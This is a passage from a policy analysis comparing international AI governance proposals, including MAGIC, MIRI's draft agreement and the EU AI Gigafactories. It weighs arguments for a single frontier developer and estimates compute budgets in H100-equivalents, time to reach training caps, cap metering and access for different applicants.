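| Framework convention | Set by level of risk | The joint laboratory, up to a ceiling | None specified | Yes | No |
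| Chips for Peace | National regulation; no fixed cap | Not applicable | None specified | No | No |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP per run; lower for existing models | Anyone with an authorised exception | Suggested in a follow-up post; no amount | No | No |

### The case for a sole developer

The argument for giving one project a monopoly has three premises:

1. Frontier training is too dangerous to leave open to anyone who can pay for it.
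2. A ban alone would be unstable, or would waste the benefits that more advanced AI could bring.
3. One secure project can continue the work safely.

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that auditing a finished model could come too late, because the model may acquire dangerous abilities during training. Developers have also discovered some abilities only after millions of people had started using a model. Miotti adds that, under their voluntary safety policies, companies treat a model as safe until tests show otherwise and can break their own rules if a competitor seems reckless.

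These are good reasons for outside control over large training runs, but such control does not require a monopoly. A regulator with the power to stop a run could supervise several developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, with a compute threshold that triggers oversight.

A country that gains nothing from a ban has a reason to cheat, whereas MAGIC would give it a stake in a legal project. Hausenloy and colleagues call inclusive membership a core incentive for states that would otherwise be left out of the race. But MAGIC's monopoly would need the same inspections as a ban, because a secret project would undermine either. MAGIC could also create new suspicions, since most members would have no access to the most advanced research.

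The claim about waste is only partly convincing. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using today's models and build many specialised ones, but Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would still forgo real benefits. They also concede that the halt might fail, and that leaders might one day have to decide whether to restart their own project in response to a rival's covert one. A joint project would put its members in a better position if that happened. This may be the best practical argument for a joint project, but it also gives outsiders a reason to fear one.

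The third premise has the least support. Hausenloy and colleagues say they lack substantial empirical evidence for the safer designs MAGIC depends on. They also expect these systems to be less capable at first, a drawback they call a "safety tax". Removing competitors would make this drawback easier to accept, because MAGIC would not lose customers by moving slowly. But it would not give researchers a way to prove a model safe, which Miotti acknowledges experts do not yet know how to do.

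Scher and colleagues reject joint development because, they argue, nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow human values, and an international body would not know either. They would allow a globally monitored project later, perhaps after safety researchers had been solving such problems for years. Both camps think frontier training is dangerous and needs a cap, but they disagree about whether anyone should continue it before the safety problem is solved.

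### Objections to a monopoly

MAGIC's exemption from the cap is hard to justify. International ownership does not make training above the cap safe if it could cause a catastrophe, and if such training is safe enough for MAGIC, governments will want exemptions for their own urgent projects. Supporters can answer that the risk depends on the developer as well as the size of the run, and that MAGIC would have better security and no rivals to beat. This reasonably addresses theft and haste, but does little about the risk that a model behaves in ways its makers did not foresee. The framework convention's ceiling on the laboratory offers more protection against that risk.

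A monopoly would also concentrate power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists internal power grabs and the theft of model weights among the dangers, and recommends that a board set red lines on the authority given to AI systems. Hausenloy and colleagues rely on broad membership and shared benefits, and Miotti promises democratic oversight. Neither paper specifies how members would vote or how they could remove MAGIC's leaders, and a right to share in the income would not help a member stop a dangerous training run.

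Scher and colleagues face a similar objection, because their agreement involves inspecting data centres and tracking researchers. They reply that the current path is worse, since perhaps one to ten people might control superintelligence. This comparison supports a halt more than it supports MAGIC, because nobody has superintelligence under a halt, whereas a successful MAGIC would eventually have it and the outcome would then depend on who controlled MAGIC.

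Putting the most advanced models in one place makes that place an obvious target. MAGIC's planned defences include computers isolated from the internet, biometric locks, and separate teams that know only their own part of the work. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. The Manhattan Project is a poor example because Soviet spies worked on it.

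Even published safety research could help others build more capable models. If MAGIC found a way to get the same performance from smaller models, other developers might apply it to their largest ones. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting results before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. This would limit one of the benefits for which countries joined.

A single laboratory might also settle on the wrong approach. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that diverse research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest an alternative, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories that each choose their own scientific direction. This would reduce dependence on one site, but it would be harder to control and would have the same security problem as Bengio's network.

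Finally, the proposals do not agree on how the limit would be lifted. MAGIC could build more capable systems once its researchers and world leaders had "compelling affirmative evidence" of safety, but Miotti does not define a test or say what would happen if they disagreed. *A Narrow Path* sets a time goal rather than a safety standard, aiming for at least 20 years without superintelligence. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting their restrictions, including a consensus that safety methods work and strong controls on misuse, but leave the details open. Their voting rule is clearer and requires both the United States and China to consent to any permanent loosening of the cap, so either could keep it in place indefinitely.

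## Money, scale and access compared

The MAGIC proposal includes a training cap but no budget. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) and EuroHPC both give budgets, and neither proposes a cap. The table shows how much each proposal specifies. It leaves out Chips for Peace and MIRI's draft agreement because they would not create a joint facility.

| Proposal | What is pooled | Sum and period | Share that buys compute | H100-equivalents | Who pays | Who may use it | Who decides on use | Training cap | Status, December 2026 |
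|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIS | Laboratories and posts | €100m per laboratory, then up to €30m a year | Not stated | Not stated | Mainly host countries | Staff, fellows, visitors, students | Not stated | None | Research units exist; no intergovernmental body |
| CLAIRE | A hub and a network | Not stated in 2018; later €100bn for 2024–2029 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated in 2018 | Visiting scientists | Not stated | None | Not built |
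| LAION | One cluster and its open models | About $5bn; period not stated | Not stated | At least 100,000 | EU, US, UK, Canada, Australia | Researchers; anyone, for the models | Not stated | None; opposes a slowdown | Petition never submitted |
| EDIRAS | Access time, data and advice | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | EU | Scientists at public, non-profit institutions | Not stated | None | RAISE resembles it |
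| CFG blueprint | A laboratory and its compute | €30–35bn over three years | Nearly four fifths | At least 800,000 | EU, governments, companies | Programme teams, licensees, tenants | Programme directors, under a board of members | None; internal thresholds | Not built |
| AI Gigafactories | Access time | €1bn from the EU, perhaps €5bn, at least matched by states; five years of service | All, including support services | 220,000, later 600,000 | Public buyers pay for time; consortia build | Public users and paying customers | Each public buyer for its share; operators for the rest | None | Large lot closed 3 December; medium lot open |
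| RAISE | Compute, data and training | €107m for the pilot, €600m for access | About 85% | About 6,800 for five years | EU | Researchers | Long-term governance undecided | None | Pilot |
| UN fund | Money and donated services | $1–3bn at first, over roughly two to four years | Not stated | Not stated | Voluntary donors | Mainly tier 0 countries | Fund's board and national centres | None | Proposed; pledges unclear |
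| ICAIN | Loans of computing time | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Members, partly in kind | Researchers without other access | ICAIN | None | Operating; hours granted unknown |
| US-led partnership | Frontier clusters | Hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030 | Not stated | Tens of millions | US, allies, companies | US first, then partners | In practice, the US | None | Paper only |
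| Public AI Company | Models and data | $150,000 for a three-month trial | All of the trial sum | About 46 for three months | Governments and investors | Customers in each country | Not stated | None | Paper only |
| Bridge-power partnership | Money, chips, data, staff | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Members | Members' governments and industries | Founders | None | Paper only |
| Other academic designs (Ho, Sastry, Bengio, Forethought) | Laboratories, models or both | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Mostly governments | Varies | Varies | None, except in Forethought's 2026 plan | Papers only |
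| MAGIC | All frontier development | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Member states | Its own staff; perhaps others through a compute bank | MAGIC | 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone else | No treaty |
| The Island, GUARD, framework convention | All frontier development | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Mainly their own staff | Not stated | Ban on outsiders | Proposals only |

Governments have firmly committed very little of this money, nearly all of it for the first phase of the Gigafactories.

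### Converting the budgets into chips

CFG's €25 billion for data centres would have bought 200,000 GB200 units of two chips each. If each chip is at least twice as fast as an H100, the conversion is:

200,000 units × 2 chips × 2 = 800,000 H100-equivalents

€25 billion ÷ 800,000 ≈ €31,000 per H100-equivalent

EuroHPC's figures imply a higher price than CFG's. EuroHPC expects a Gigafactory to need at least €4–5 billion. If €4 billion pays for 75,000 H100-equivalents and €5 billion for 100,000, each costs €50,000 to €53,000, and €25 billion would buy only 470,000 to 500,000. Part of the difference arises because EuroHPC's estimate includes the cost of operating the site and CFG's €25 billion does not.

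Epoch AI, a research group that works out the capacity of data centres from satellite images, permits and other evidence, has published an estimate for a real site of similar size. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Huawei uses its own chips there, so a European buyer with access to Nvidia's should pay less. Still, CFG's price looks like the optimistic end of the range.

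The Gigafactories need no conversion from money, since the tender sets their size directly. Seven sites at the lower minimum would have:

7 × 75,000 = 525,000 H100-equivalents

The tender requires more of the three large ones, which raises the total to 600,000. The minimum in Phase 1, the only phase with firm funding, is 4 × 25,000 + 3 × 40,000 = 220,000.

The public will be able to use only part of that. At the assumed €2 per chip-hour, €2 billion of EU and national money for Phase 1 would buy a billion chip-hours, or about 23,000 chips running continuously for five years.

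The United Nations report proposes $1 billion to $3 billion for its fund but gives no figure for compute. If the whole fund went on renting chips at $2 an hour each for four years, it would supply 14,000 to 43,000 H100-equivalents, which is an upper limit. If a quarter went on compute, as in the tier 0 example, the range would be about 3,600 to 10,700, shared among dozens of countries.

### The largest private clusters

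Epoch AI's estimates for late November 2026 put all of these plans in perspective.

| Facility or plan | H100-equivalents | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 1 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 1 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1 |
| CFG blueprint | At least 800,000 | 1–5 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 1 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 1 |
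| Gigafactories, full minimum under the tender | 600,000 | At least 7 |
| Gigafactories, all at the lower minimum | 525,000 | At least 7 |
| Gigafactories, Phase 1 | 220,000 | At least 7 |
| UN fund, if $3 billion bought nothing but compute | 43,000 | Not stated |
| Public purchase in Gigafactories, Phase 1 | 23,000 | At least 7 |

In 2024, CFG proposed that Europe match the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026, which it estimated would take 800,000 H100-equivalents. That estimate still looks about right, since a single campus of that size would rank close to third among AI campuses today. But Europe would have had to start spending almost at once to meet the 2026 date.

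The first large Gigafactories are due to open around mid-2028 with 40,000 H100-equivalents each, fewer than the largest site already had in 2024. Colossus 1 reached 100,000 in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has since doubled every seven months. Epoch's June 2026 projections put Meta's Hyperion site at 3.7 million by January 2028.

Portugal, which wants a Gigafactory at Sines, already has a private data centre there. Epoch AI estimated its capacity at 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 and expects it to reach 470,000 by September 2027, with Microsoft as the user. If that forecast is right, an American company will be using a European site more than four times the minimum size of a large Gigafactory before any Gigafactory opens.

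The comparison has several weaknesses:

- Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that its estimates of computing power load are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 per cent of the time. The same page adds that a site may run many jobs at once, so its size is not the size of a training run.
- According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered about 44 per cent of the world's AI compute in September.
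- Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by peak performance, whereas EuroHPC's formula also weighs memory speed and rewards 4-bit arithmetic. A European total may therefore look larger than it would by Epoch AI's method.
- Companies have more than one site. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, three times the seven Gigafactories at the lower minimum.

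The Gigafactories could hold nearly twice the computing power that the tender requires. The seven sites must together support at least 930 megawatts of computing equipment in Phase 2, and the tender allows 1.5 to 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 uses about 0.84 kilowatts of capacity for each. If the sites were filled with chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, they would hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The tender gives extra points for scale but no extra money, so reaching that size depends on whether the consortia can find customers.

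In 2024 Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips across all eight EuroHPC supercomputers, most of them from older generations. Phase 1 alone would give Europe about seven times that number, which matters a great deal to researchers who do not need a frontier cluster.

### How quickly a facility reaches a cap

A cluster that looks small beside Colossus 2 can still reach a training cap very quickly. With 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40 per cent utilisation, the time is:

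seconds = cap in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)

A run on 75,000 H100-equivalents, at 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National centre in the tier 0 example | 70 | 4 days | 14 months | 11 years | 113 years |
| Small university cluster | 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
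| Large Gigafactory, Phase 1 | 40,000 | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 7 days | 72 days |
| Gigafactory, lower minimum | 75,000 | 6 minutes | 9 hours | 4 days | 39 days |
| One of five CFG hubs | 160,000 | 3 minutes | 4 hours | 43 hours | 18 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 17 seconds | 28 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days |

MAGIC and MIRI's draft agreement both set their upper limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which a Gigafactory could reach in about ten hours. MIRI's draft would require approval for new runs above 10²² FLOP, which a Gigafactory could reach in six minutes, and would ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, which would take just under an hour. A Gigafactory would cross the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in four days.

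Even an ordinary research grant could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per model. The university group in the earlier example, with 2,000 chips for three months, would stay within the limit only by dividing its 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP among at least seven models.

The facility itself would have plenty to do. In a year, 75,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 950 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each.

### What operating under a cap would require

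The operator would first need a limit on run size that it could put in a contract. H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation take about 694,000 chip-hours to reach the legal maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP, but a skilled team that achieved 60 per cent would reach it in 463,000. To ensure that no user could exceed the maximum, the operator would have to assume full utilisation, which lowers the limit to 278,000 hours. It would then have to halve that limit, because an H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. A limit of 139,000 hours would be simple to enforce, but it would stop a typical 16-bit user at a fifth of the legal maximum.

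The rule must therefore specify how to count operations in different number formats, and the operator needs a meter that records actual operations as well as hours. Gigafactories will have some oversight in place, but none of it measures the size of a run. They must screen their users, the regulation published on EUR-Lex requires an annual audit report on how people used the EU's share, and the public governance body will monitor the types of user.

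Metering would be easiest where the operator provides the most help. The tender's managed platforms may include experiment tracking and a model registry, which could keep a running total for each model. Expert users with direct control of the hardware install their own software, so the operator might see only how many chips they used and for how long. The hardest case is a cloud company that rents a block of chips and runs its own services on them. A cap would then need a contract clause that extends metering to those chips.

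Someone must also decide whether a team may combine training runs. A team could train a model to 9 × 10²³ FLOP, save it and resume the next day under a new project number. After ten such jobs, the model's training would have used nine times the limit, though each job stayed under it. The obvious solution is to count all the compute used to train a model, including the compute used for any earlier model it started from. MIRI's separate limit on further training addresses the same problem.

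Counting by model would require sites to share records, since a team could otherwise avoid the count by doing one stage in Germany and the next in Spain. The seven Gigafactories could share a registry because they have a common public buyer, but a national supercomputer or a private cloud outside the scheme would also have to join. The rule would also have to cover teams that train separate models and then merge them. A facility could adopt all these measures before any treaty existed, though it would take on some extra administration and probably lose a few customers.

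### Four hard cases

The proposals often promise access to "researchers" or "industry". Four particular applicants show how much they would actually get.

| Proposal | University group in a member state | Start-up in a member state | University in a country that pays nothing | Team wanting a frontier-scale run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | Published models and training data; machine time not stated | Published models | Published models | Only as the facility's own project |
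| CFG blueprint | Funding and compute if a programme director selects it | A programme contract, rented spare time, open or licensed models | Open models; some programmes, under security rules | Only as an approved scaling programme |
| AI Gigafactories | Free EU time for public universities; amount not stated | Free EU time for innovation; amount not stated | Depends on the country | Free time for open models, if EuroHPC holds a competition |
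| UN fund | Nothing in a rich donor country | Nothing in a rich donor country | Help through a national centre, if the country is in tier 0 or 1 | Nothing |
| ICAIN | A loan of time if it has no other source | Not stated | A loan of time for an accepted project | Nothing |
| Bridge-power partnership | Not stated | Probably a licensed model | Not stated | Only as the partnership's own project |
| MAGIC | Scientific findings; perhaps a compute bank | Its own training below the cap; perhaps a compute bank | Nothing outside the treaty | Only MAGIC's researchers |
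| MIRI's draft | Runs up to 10²² FLOP without approval, at its own cost | The same | The same for members; others might rent | A ban, unless officials authorise an exception |

A public university in a member state does best under the Gigafactory rules. It pays nothing to use the EU's share of computing time, and EU-funded projects also get priority in scheduling. A private university is less certain of free use, because it may fit none of the categories guaranteed it by the regulation published on EUR-Lex.

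No university has a right to a set amount of computing time, although there is nearly enough money to guarantee one. RAISE's €600 million might buy 300 million chip-hours. If the Commission divided these equally among 10,000 research groups over five years, each would get 6,000 hours a year, or almost 10²² FLOP a year at 40 per cent utilisation. The Commission could guarantee this allowance if the Gigafactories open at about €2 per chip-hour, but it would then have less for the few groups with large projects.

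Whether a start-up gets free Gigafactory time depends largely on what counts as innovation. Training a new product would probably qualify, but running it for paying customers might not, and the start-up would then have to rent chips at a commercial price. EuroHPC's board must correct any significant imbalance between types of user, which gives start-ups some protection. A member state may also donate part of its own time to the EU pool, where start-ups and small companies get priority for it. CFG's design offers less machine time but could give the start-up a finished model, which would save it the cost of training.

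Under the EU scheme, universities in countries that pay nothing have three different levels of access. If an EU member state pledges no money for a Gigafactory, its universities can still use the EU's half of the public time and lose only the national half. A British university is also eligible for EU time. A university in a tier 0 country has no claim on free time and may not even qualify as a paying customer, because EuroHPC JU limits eligibility mainly to the EU's partners and members of the OECD, which are mostly rich countries. The UN fund and ICAIN are meant for universities in this last group.

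Almost every proposal offers the least to teams with frontier-scale projects. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in November 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If that run lasted 90 days, the same work would take a 100,000-chip Gigafactory more than six years. CFG's 800,000 chips would take about nine months, but only if all the hubs could work as one machine.

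A Gigafactory could handle a smaller run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the run would take 69 million chip-hours, or about €139 million at €2 an hour. That is more than two thirds of the computing time that the EU's own €200 million would buy at a large site over five years. EuroHPC's board would have to favour one team over thousands of other users, and the operator would have to clear the machine for at least 72 days.
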